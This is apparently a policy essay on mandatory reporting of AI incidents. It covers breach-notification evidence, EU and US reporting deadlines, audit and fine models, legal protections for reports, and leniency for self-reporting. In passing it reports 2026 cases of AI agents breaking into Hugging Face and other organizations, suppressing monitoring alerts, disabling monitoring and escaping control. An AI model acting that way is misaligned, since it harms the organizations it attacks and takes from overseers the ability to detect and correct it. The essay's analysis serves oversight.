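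Murciano-Goroff tested whether California's law led companies to take more care of their systems. Web servers normally reveal which version of their software they run, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, had kept this information for 213,810 US companies. The study compared restaurants, shops, nursing homes and similar local businesses inside and outside California, because those outside were unlikely to hold Californians' data. The law led Californian companies to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or roughly ten days. In one of the study's examples, the yearly chance of a successful hack was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software, so ten days would hardly matter. However, companies may have spent more on parts of security other than server updates. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*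 found that companies were more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after these laws.

Studies disagree on whether notification laws reduce the number of breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in their number or size, while other research using a similar method found a significant drop. Counting breaches is a poor test in any case because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, a notification law brings more breaches into the statistics. If a law prevented some breaches and exposed others that companies would have hidden, the count might not change.

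Lawmakers expected damage to a company's reputation to provide most of the incentive, but that damage can be slight. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no decline in revenue at a retailer that had suffered a breach. TJ Maxx, another retailer, reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

The state laws are therefore better evidence that mandatory reporting produces information than that it makes companies secure. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because nobody knows how many breaches companies still hid. It also may not apply to AI. When a company loses customer data, some of the victims will find fraudulent charges on their cards even if the company doesn't notify them, whereas most control incidents leave no such evidence.

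### Quick notices in Europe and a slow rule in the United States

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, balances speed and accuracy by splitting incident reports into stages. It covers energy, transport, health, cloud computing and other important sectors. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It must send an initial assessment of the severity within 72 hours and a final report with the likely root cause within a month of that assessment. The authorities should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible and give advice on request. Member states must set a maximum fine for the most critical companies of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

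Under a similar schedule, OpenAI could have alerted Services Australia to the Medicare incident on the first day and explained it later.

The United States chose much the same deadlines for its critical infrastructure, but they are not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), signed in March 2022, will require companies to report a major cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The duty does not start until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, then missed a May 2026 target and set a new one for September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

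CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still pending on November 10, and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that such reviews have often taken only a few weeks. It also notes that the text is not public, so nobody outside the government knows how much CISA has changed the draft. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

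Poireault quotes an industry estimate that the draft rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. Most would be covered because they are larger than a small business. Large AI developers would probably fall under the information technology sector, but the rule's coverage of victims may matter more for AI. If an AI agent broke into the systems of a hospital or a power company, the victim would have to report it within 72 hours, whether or not the developer did.

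CIRCIA sets no fine for a late report. CISA can ask a company for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can take the company to court. The government can also bar a federal contractor from further contracts, which could cost a company that depends on them more than any fine in the AI laws.

### Laube and Böhme's model of mandatory reporting

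Laube and Böhme use game theory to work out when a duty to report breaches to an authority makes society better off. Their model has a regulator and two identical companies. Each company chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report any breach it finds. A breach at one company can spread to the other. When a company reports, the authority passes on what it has learned, which makes the breach less likely to spread. The benefit goes entirely to the other company, so neither has a selfish reason to report.

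The regulator chooses how often to audit. An audit always finds a breach, and a company that has not reported it pays a sanction. Write *d* for the cost of disclosing a breach, *S* for the sanction and *a* for the probability of an audit. A company that reports pays *d*. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless an audit comes, in which case it pays the disclosure cost after all, plus the sanction. It therefore reports if

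*d* ≤ *a* × (*d* + *S*), or equivalently *a* ≥ *d* / (*d* + *S*)

This is a special case of the earlier inequality, in which reporting has no private benefit and only audits can expose a hidden breach. If disclosure costs $3 million and the sanction is also $3 million, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. It has to audit three quarters of them if the sanction is $1 million, and a tenth if the sanction is $27 million. Without audits, no sanction is large enough, because the company never has to pay it.

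Laube and Böhme apply the first case to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees. A 50% audit rate would mean 40,000 audits in each period. Raising the sanction would reduce that number, but it would also punish companies more heavily for breaches they never noticed, because an auditor can't tell whether an unreported breach was hidden or missed. In the model, companies miss one breach in five. At the lowest audit rate that makes companies report, a company that missed a breach expects to lose exactly as much as one that reported it. If the regulator relies on rare audits and a $27 million sanction, the company that missed the breach has a one-in-ten chance of losing $30 million.

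A mandate can therefore leave everyone worse off when disclosure is expensive, breaches rarely spread, companies often fail to notice them, or the authority does little with the reports. Frequent audits can also push companies into spending more on security than the breaches justify. Laube and Böhme consider mandatory reporting to authorities questionable without evidence that authorities can turn reports into useful advice. In 2015, they knew of no such evidence.

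Some of these conditions are more favorable for AI. Weaknesses spread easily among models, so warnings could be valuable. There are also few frontier developers. If there were ten, auditing them all annually would take ten audits instead of 40,000. But the assumption that audits find everything is unrealistic for companies whose agents produce more data than people can read. If an audit uncovered only half of the hidden incidents, a developer hiding one would still have a 50% chance of escaping detection even if every developer were audited, and the sanction would have to be at least as large as the loss from disclosure.

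The missed breaches are a bigger worry, given how long some of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed. A law can avoid penalizing companies for not reporting breaches they don't know about by starting the reporting deadline at discovery, as California's does, but this rewards poor monitoring unless the law also sets a minimum standard for monitoring. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, a companion paper, Laube and Böhme predict that mandatory reporting leads companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Some extra spending on detection would probably be welcome among AI developers.

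### Deadlines and fines in the AI laws

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, as Fischer and Presta report. The EU AI Act doesn't specify a number of days for general-purpose models, but its voluntary code of practice calls for an initial report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two to 15 days for other serious incidents. The Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

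Few of the 2026 incidents clearly fell under these laws, but they show how the deadlines would apply. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within a week or two of detecting it, which would have met California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed both deadlines.

The fines differ much more than the deadlines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer's revenue is above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still report incidents but faces no fine if it doesn't. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion,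 the maximum would be $600 million.

### How much a $1 million fine can change

If SB 53 covered the company in the earlier false-refund example, its maximum fine of $1 million would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, because the company had a 10% chance of being found out. Staying silent would still cost $1.3 million less than reporting.

A frontier developer is likely to have more at stake. Suppose that reporting an escaped agent would cost it $20 million in delayed releases, outside investigators and lost contracts, and would bring it no benefit. The figures are invented, but $20 million is plausible for a company with billions in revenue. The table shows how much the developer would have to lose if an unreported incident were discovered for reporting to be the cheaper choice.

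| Chance of exposure | Loss needed on exposure | Part from SB 53's maximum fine | Part from reputation, lawsuits and lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $1 million | $199 million |
| 25% | $80 million | $1 million | $79 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $1 million | $39 million |
| 100% | $20 million | $1 million | $19 million |

Even if exposure is certain, the fine is at most a twentieth of the loss needed to motivate reporting. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 25% would reduce the loss needed by $120 million. Increasing the fine tenfold would help far less, because at a 10% chance of exposure, $190 million would still have to come from other losses.

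Even the EU's maximum fine may not give a company enough reason to report, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and an unclear threshold can leave the company doubting that the law covered the incident. If exposure always led to the maximum fine of $600 million, the expected fine would exceed the $20 million cost of reporting once the chance of exposure was above about 3%. But suppose the developer expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court would agree it had to report. Its doubt about the threshold then cuts the expected fine from $60 million to $15 million, which is less than the cost of reporting even if exposure is certain.

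Other laws add little to what a company stands to lose by not reporting an incident. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Merken and Scarcella write that prosecutors could still argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the agent's conduct.

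California's fine may still have some effect, because it makes failing to report illegal, which gets companies' lawyers involved. The state breach laws also worked despite small penalties. But reporting under those laws did companies little harm, whereas a report under SB 53 can be a damaging admission.

### How hidden incidents come to light

The people most likely to expose an incident that a developer has kept secret are auditors, investigators with access to the developer's records, employees and victims.

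Auditors are useful only if they see the raw records. A developer that has hidden an incident will not put it in the summary it prepares for the auditor, so the auditor has to choose which agent runs to examine and must be able to question the staff who monitor those runs. Auditors who depend on the developer for future work may not look very hard. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditors or rotating them among developers.

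Investigators depend on companies keeping records. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve everything related to it. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that Alabama issued a subpoena on August 20 and California on September 30. Such demands come only after an incident is public, and they can't recover what a company has already deleted. If Anthropic had kept its logs for only 90 days, the records of the visa applications from May would have been gone by the end of August. CISA's draft rule would make companies keep records of a reported incident for two years. That helps with reported incidents, but exposing hidden ones requires a duty to keep agents' logs whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Storing the complete logs of thousands of agents is expensive, so a law might limit the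 duty to agents with internet access or other dangerous permissions.

Employees often learn of an incident before outsiders do. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks from retaliation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Even so, the OpenAI employees who said they had known about the wiki for weeks spoke to Reuters only after outsiders had uncovered it. A reward might bring people forward sooner. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At the same rates, someone who exposed a single violation of SB 53 would receive at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer risking a career at a leading AI company. A low maximum fine therefore weakens detection as well as deterrence, unless the state pays rewards from another source.

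Victims and other outsiders have probably exposed more incidents so far, including the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts, than any official process has. But a hacked company may see only an unfamiliar address in its logs, which doesn't show which developer's agents were responsible. An authority that received reports from victims could ask each developer whether the times and addresses matched its agents' activity. A developer that gave a false answer would take a much greater legal risk than one that had said nothing. This would cost little compared with an audit, but it wouldn't catch an incident that stays inside the developer's own systems.

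### The EU's first use of its powers

The EU has begun to test whether an authority can get more information from developers than they volunteer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had acted over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a similar case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation, as do Fischer and Presta. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced only that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents they had already disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*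 (2026).

A company can leave awkward details out of a voluntary statement, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The AI Office could therefore request details of the incidents without first settling whether they were reportable, as long as the Act covers models in testing.

Both companies had disclosed something and were asked more questions as a result, which could discourage reporting, as the White House's response to Anthropic could. OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office could avoid discouraging reports by pursuing unreported incidents at least as hard as reported ones.

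### Federal bills in the United States

Merken and Scarcella describe two of several proposals Congress is considering that would put new duties on AI developers. One would make companies report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The other, a Senate proposal, would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors from both parties on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would use the same computing threshold as SB 53 and apply regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face break-in would almost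 certainly have qualified.

The bill would also raise the chance of being found out, at least for the biggest companies. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the very largest, perhaps five companies, would have to permanently retain an outside organization to assess them. That organization would have 72 hours to alert the government if it found signs of a catastrophic risk.

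The bill is weaker elsewhere. It gives the office that receives the reports no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas, so officials could not check a developer's account of an incident. Members of the public, including a developer's employees, could use the confidential reporting channel, but the bill as introduced does not protect employees from being fired for doing so, though an earlier draft from the same effort did. The fines of up to $10 million per violation per day apply to developers that defy an emergency order to restrict a model, which the Commerce Secretary could issue only if a catastrophe were imminent.

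The FRONTIER Act would also replace the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. Since those rules cover so few incidents, replacing them would probably increase reporting. But the act has no clause that would end the override if a court struck down the federal reporting requirement. If that happened and the rest of the act stayed in place, developers could have no duty to report under either federal or state AI law.

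## Protecting the information that companies report

Besides penalizing companies that fail to report, a legislature can encourage reporting by restricting what others may do with a report after a company files it. Companies need some reassurance because, as Hoefer warned, the details that would help prevent the next incident would also help in a lawsuit. An account of which safeguards failed would help another developer check its own systems for the same weakness, but a plaintiff's lawyer would search it for proof that the company had been careless.

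### What California took from OpenAI's own statements

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the company is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

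California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* takes part of its evidence from OpenAI. It cites the company's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Finally, it uses OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, which the company had given to Bonta's office.

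This does not show that OpenAI was sued for being candid. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and Bonta complains, among other things, that OpenAI disclosed too little. He accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

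Other lawyers have used developers' statements in similar ways. In its August subpoena, the office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the incident partly by OpenAI's blog post, as it stood on August 6. The state also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Four nonprofits sued several developers on November 12, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cited the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude from these cases that it is safer to write less.

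### Four protections and what they leave exposed

An exemption from public-records laws stops journalists, competitors and plaintiffs from getting a report by asking the agency for it. American agencies can often withhold confidential business information anyway, but a company can't be sure in advance that they will. The exemption doesn't stop the agency from using the report, or a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

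A limited-use rule restricts what government may use a company's report for. It usually stops regulators from punishing the company based on its report, and in some laws it also keeps the report out of court. But regulators can still collect the same facts in other ways, for example by demanding the company's logs.

Immunity for sharing protects a company from claims that it should not have shared the information. A customer might object that the logs contained private emails, or a competition authority might object to rivals exchanging information. This immunity does not cover the poor security that let the attackers in, which is what most victims would sue over.

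The last protection concerns legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and some documents prepared for litigation, from opposing parties. A company that shows a privileged document to an agency usually loses the privilege against everyone, because most US courts don't let a company waive it for the agency alone. A legislature can preserve the privilege for documents shared in incident reports, but this doesn't protect documents that were never privileged.

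These protections would have given OpenAI little protection in California. The company had already published much of what Bonta cites, and his claims are about its testing and promises, not its decision to share information. A limited-use rule could have kept the figure of 80 out of the complaint only if it had covered what OpenAI told the attorney general's office.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

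Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to exchange technical warnings with the government and each other. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or the flaw it exploited, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks the attack. Nobody can sue a private company for sharing this information if the company follows the Act's conditions, which include removing unrelated personal details. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange it.

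The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 1504* contains the other protections. Agencies must withhold the reported information from the public "without discretion", and the company keeps any legal privilege over it. Governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

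The Act protects only a small part of what an incident report needs to contain. If an agent escaped and attacked a hosting company, the agent's network address and the flaw it exploited would probably count as indicators, but the developer's explanation of why nobody noticed for a week probably would not. The Act would also be a poor fit for Anthropic's visa applications, which involved no attack.

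Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he recommends adding terms for problems such as distillation attacks, which steal a model by querying it.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and its protections lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress has since revived them for short periods. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants it to include limits on government contact with social media companies. One bill would have retroactively protected information shared during the shutdown, but companies deciding whether to share at the time could not count on that.

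Sources differ on how many times the Act has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) counts "a handful". The current extension ends on December 11. On December 8, House members introduced a bill that would fund the government until March 19 and extend the Act again. Three dozen business groups had asked for a ten-year extension, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026).

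Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Established members have contracts and working relationships that a short gap does not undo. A developer that has never shared would have to build these under a law that may expire in a few months.

### CIRCIA's protection against use in court

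CIRCIA, whose reporting duty has yet to take effect, goes further. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 681e* exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws, and filing one does not waive privilege. CISA must also remove the victim's name before sharing the information with the public or infrastructure operators.

No government may regulate or punish a company using information it obtained solely from the company's report to CISA. A regulator that learns of the incident from another source, such as a newspaper, can therefore investigate as usual. If a regulator expressly lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA, a company that does so avoids filing a second report but loses the protection against that regulator.

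The strongest clause bars anyone from using the report as evidence in court or obtaining it through discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents. The clause also covers drafts and other records that the company made solely for reporting.

Suppose hackers steal patient records from a hospital, which reports the theft to CISA. Patients can't sue the hospital for reporting or get the report, but they can sue over the theft and demand the server logs, the staff's emails and any analysis that the hospital wrote for its own use. The words "sole purpose" therefore give companies a reason to write a protected document for CISA and a separate, more cautiously worded one for their own engineers.

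CIRCIA's protections suit victims of attacks better than developers whose agents attack others. Federal agencies may use a report to investigate and prosecute a crime arising from the incident. A hospital attacked by criminals has good reason to want this, but if a developer's agent attacked the hospital, the investigation may lead to the developer. Prosecutors could not show a jury the developer's report, but they could use it to work out which records to demand.

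### Australia's limited-use rules

In 2021, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-defense agency, told a parliamentary committee that lawyers had slowed the agency's response to an attack on a well-known company. The agency had learned of the attack from the press. Two weeks later it could still give only generic advice, and three months after that the attackers returned.

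Australia passed legislation in November 2024 to make companies less wary of asking for help. It limits the use of information that a company affected by a cyber incident voluntarily gives the Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who organizes the government's response. They may use the information to help the company, warn others and brief ministers, but they may not use it or share it to investigate the company for breaking civil or regulatory law. Similar limits cover the reports that many businesses must now file when they pay a ransom.

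The rules allow some use of the reported information in criminal investigations, but courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the company that provided it, unless the case is about lying to the authorities. The government has stressed that this is not a safe harbor. A privacy regulator can still open its own investigation and demand the same facts from the company directly.

This protection probably would not have applied when OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare portal. OpenAI wrote to a different agency, and the rules are designed for organizations that suffer an incident, not those that cause one. The rules are only two years old, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed how companies behave.

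| Law | Public access | Limits on use | Immunity for sharing | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2015 Act | Exempt from records requests | Governments can't regulate lawful activities with it; no general bar on use in court | Yes, if the company follows the Act's conditions | Kept |
| CIRCIA | Exempt from records requests | Regulators can't use a report obtained solely through CISA, with one exception; courts can't admit it | Only for suits based solely on the report | Kept |
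| Australia, 2024 | Officials may disclose it only for listed purposes | No civil or regulatory enforcement; courts generally can't admit it | For good-faith reports of ransom payments | Kept |
| California SB 53 | Exempt from records requests | None | None | No special rule |

### What companies got back for sharing

The best evidence on whether such protections work comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security has run under the 2015 Act since 2016. Members connect their computers to the system and can send and receive indicators within minutes. In June 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organizations outside the federal government had signed up, but only six were contributing anything.

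The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants in the program had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators had fallen by 93%. The legal protections did not change during those years, so they cannot explain the decline. The inspector general attributed much of the drop in indicators to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about the connection. CISA, which runs the system, also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

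An earlier review had found that most of the indicators lacked the context members needed to act on them. An address from a past attack is of little use to a security team that doesn't know who used it, against whom, or whether it is still dangerous. Members that contributed nothing received the same feed, so a company had no selfish reason to add to it.

The figures leave out sharing through private groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, which requires its members to contribute. The Act also protects this sharing, so the figures don't show that the law failed as a whole. But the government's program shows that a company may be legally allowed to share and still see no reason to.

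Suppose the company in the refund example could report to an authority in complete secrecy. Its clients would not learn of the incident from the report, so reporting would no longer lead to $1 million in settlements and $1.5 million in lost business. It would cost only the $0.5 million for staff and lawyers. But the clients could still find out some other way, so the company would face the same 10% chance of losing $12 million whether or not it filed a secret report. Reporting would therefore be worthwhile only if it brought the company more than $0.5 million, which is more than the $0.4 million in benefits assumed earlier.

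The authority could make up the difference by giving the company a specific warning or helping with the repair. Exposure might also do less damage to a company that had already told the authorities. If reporting cut the loss from exposure from $12 million to $6 million, and the chance of exposure were 10%, the reduction would have an expected value of $0.6 million. Confidentiality only removes a deterrent, so companies also need some benefit from reporting.

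Government help has become scarcer. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year and that NIST now adds context to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogs. He blamed a lack of staff and money.

### Why lawyers discourage written findings

After a serious breach, a company often hires a law firm, which then hires the technical investigators. The company hopes this will bring the investigation under legal privilege, but it does not always work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give the security company Mandiant's report on a large data breach to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the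 threat of a lawsuit.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how companies respond to this risk, based on interviews with more than sixty people involved in the aftermath of breaches, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations for preventing another attack. Lawyers also restrict who can see the findings, sometimes excluding the company's own security staff. Insurers, who could compare many breaches and learn which defenses work, often receive very little information.

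A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), describes the same practices and adds that the lawyers' contracts and communication rules slow the response. It draws on 69 interviews, data on business relationships and a workshop. The two papers share most of their authors and probably many of their interviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither can show how many later attacks a written report would have prevented.

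Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose making investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, so companies would no longer need to put lawyers in charge or avoid writing down their findings. In exchange, a company that had suffered an attack would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Plaintiffs would lose access to some candid reports, but companies don't currently write many of those reports. Legislatures or courts would have to define the new protection carefully, since a company could otherwise label ordinary business records as part of an investigation.

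AI developers depend even more on written analysis. Their agents produce more data than people can read, so the conclusions of the few people who worked through the logs may be the only usable record of an incident. A developer that follows the October practices in full will produce such a record, but the practices can't protect it, so it may become the best evidence against the developer.

### Protecting reports about AI

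California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. But the law does not limit what the state can do with a report. The office can pass it to other agencies, and the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can use it in a lawsuit. A developer that reports deception by its model would therefore be making an awkward admission to a state that may later sue it.

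A limited-use rule modeled on CIRCIA would address this. It would have to cover developers whose agents caused harm as well as companies that were attacked. Some people will find it hard to accept that the state can't use a developer's admission that its agent broke into a hospital, but the state could still build its case from the logs.

Voluntary reports to the three agencies behind the October practices are not equally protected. CIRCIA's protections cover voluntary reports in the same way as required ones, but only if they go to CISA and concern a cyber incident. A developer that told NIST about an agent making unauthorized payments would have to rely on general law for protection.

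The largest developers also share information privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about the most serious risks. The Forum's issue brief lists six participants in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information on flaws in models, threats of theft or tampering, and dangerous capabilities such as autonomy or hacking ability. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

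This solves part of the problem with the government's automated system, because the information goes to the teams that can act on it and every participant can expect something in return. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements, but it gives no examples or figures. The agreement was in force throughout the wiki incident, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the other participants about it before September. Private contracts also don't bind regulators or courts, so they could probably subpoena material that one member had sent another.

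The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Both positions serve its members' interests, but the first also makes practical sense. If telling a competitor about a weakness started a 72-hour reporting deadline, the company's lawyers would want to approve every message.

A federal hub could extend reporting to smaller developers, researchers and users. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, which sets standards and does not punish companies. It would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The paper compares this arrangement with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the form would require as little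 information as possible but let them add as much as they wanted.

The hub would also reward companies that let it share redacted, anonymous versions of their reports. Only these companies could see other reports earlier or in more detail. That is a better deal than the government's automated system offered, though the access would be of little use until the hub had collected enough good reports.

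The proposal is less reassuring about enforcement. Staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, but would take unspecified "steps" to minimize retribution against the companies that reported them. A company's lawyers would want the statute to specify those steps. Such a hub could also pass a report to an agency that reduces fines for companies that report incidents themselves, but only with the company's consent.

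### What victims and the public lose

In the refund example, complete secrecy saved the company $2.5 million because its clients never learned from the report that attackers had taken their money. Encouraging reports this way protects the company at the expense of the people harmed. The public also loses information it needs to judge whether a developer keeps its promises. If OpenAI had sent its account of the wiki incident only to a confidential hub, the authorities would have known sooner, but the public might have had to rely on the same four outside researchers for information.

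Defenders of confidentiality reply that a law can protect the report without protecting the facts. CIRCIA protects the hospital's report but leaves its logs and ordinary records open to discovery. Similarly, American aviation law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, but lets them use its investigators' factual reports. This allows airlines to speak fairly openly to investigators without preventing crash victims from suing them.

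The reply works better for plane crashes than for AI incidents, because people harmed by a crash know it happened. A company that doesn't know an agent was in its network won't sue, so it won't use its right to demand the developer's logs. Even if the company suspects something, the developer may have deleted the logs by the time it asks for them.

Confidentiality for the report is therefore easier to defend when the law also requires the developer to notify victims separately and preserve the logs. The notice to a hacked company could be short, and the developer's analysis of why its monitoring failed could go to the authority under a limited-use rule. None of the four protections would keep the hacked company from suing. If the company in the refund example had to notify victims, it would again face most of the settlements and lost business, so it would again prefer to stay silent unless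 the law made silence expensive too.

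## Lighter penalties for companies that come forward

A regulator can make reporting more attractive without raising any fine, by penalizing companies less when they report. Under this kind of leniency, the regulator may use the report to investigate and punish the company, which a limited-use rule would prevent, but the punishment is lighter than if someone else had exposed the incident. In the refund example, a $2 million fine for poor security made silence more attractive because a silent company had only a one-in-ten chance of paying it. If the regulator fined companies that report $200,000 instead, the fine would add $200,000 to the expected cost of either choice and would no longer favor silence.

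### How large the discount should be

The standard answer comes from the law professors Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A company that reports its own violation should pay the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. If *F* is the fine for a company that gets caught and *p* is the chance of getting caught, the fine for a company that reports, *r*, should satisfy

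*r* ≤ *p* × *F*

Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%. A company that stays silent expects to pay $100,000, so a $99,000 fine for companies that report makes reporting slightly cheaper. This discount of about 90% barely changes the incentive to invest in security, because a company deciding how much to spend still expects to pay about $100,000 if something goes wrong, whether it plans to report the incident or hide it.

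Suppose ten companies have each broken the same security rule. Without leniency, the regulator catches one of them and collects $1 million. With leniency, all ten report and pay a total of $990,000, and the regulator learns about ten incidents instead of one.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect companies that report, and those companies face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In 1999, the economist Robert Innes added a third gain, which is that a violator that comes forward can start cleaning up sooner. This may be the largest gain in security, since an undisclosed flaw can keep hurting people.

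The rule also shows how high the chance of detection has to be before a given discount works. With a $1 million fine for silent companies:

| Fine for a company that reports | Discount | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | 15% | 85% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 99% | 1% |

In the last row, the regulator catches only one silent company in a hundred, so it has to cut the fine to about $10,000 before any company reports. A fine that small hardly deters carelessness, but the original fine was no better, because companies that stayed silent already expected to pay only $10,000 on average. Leniency can get companies to report, but deterring carelessness requires better detection or a larger fine for concealment.

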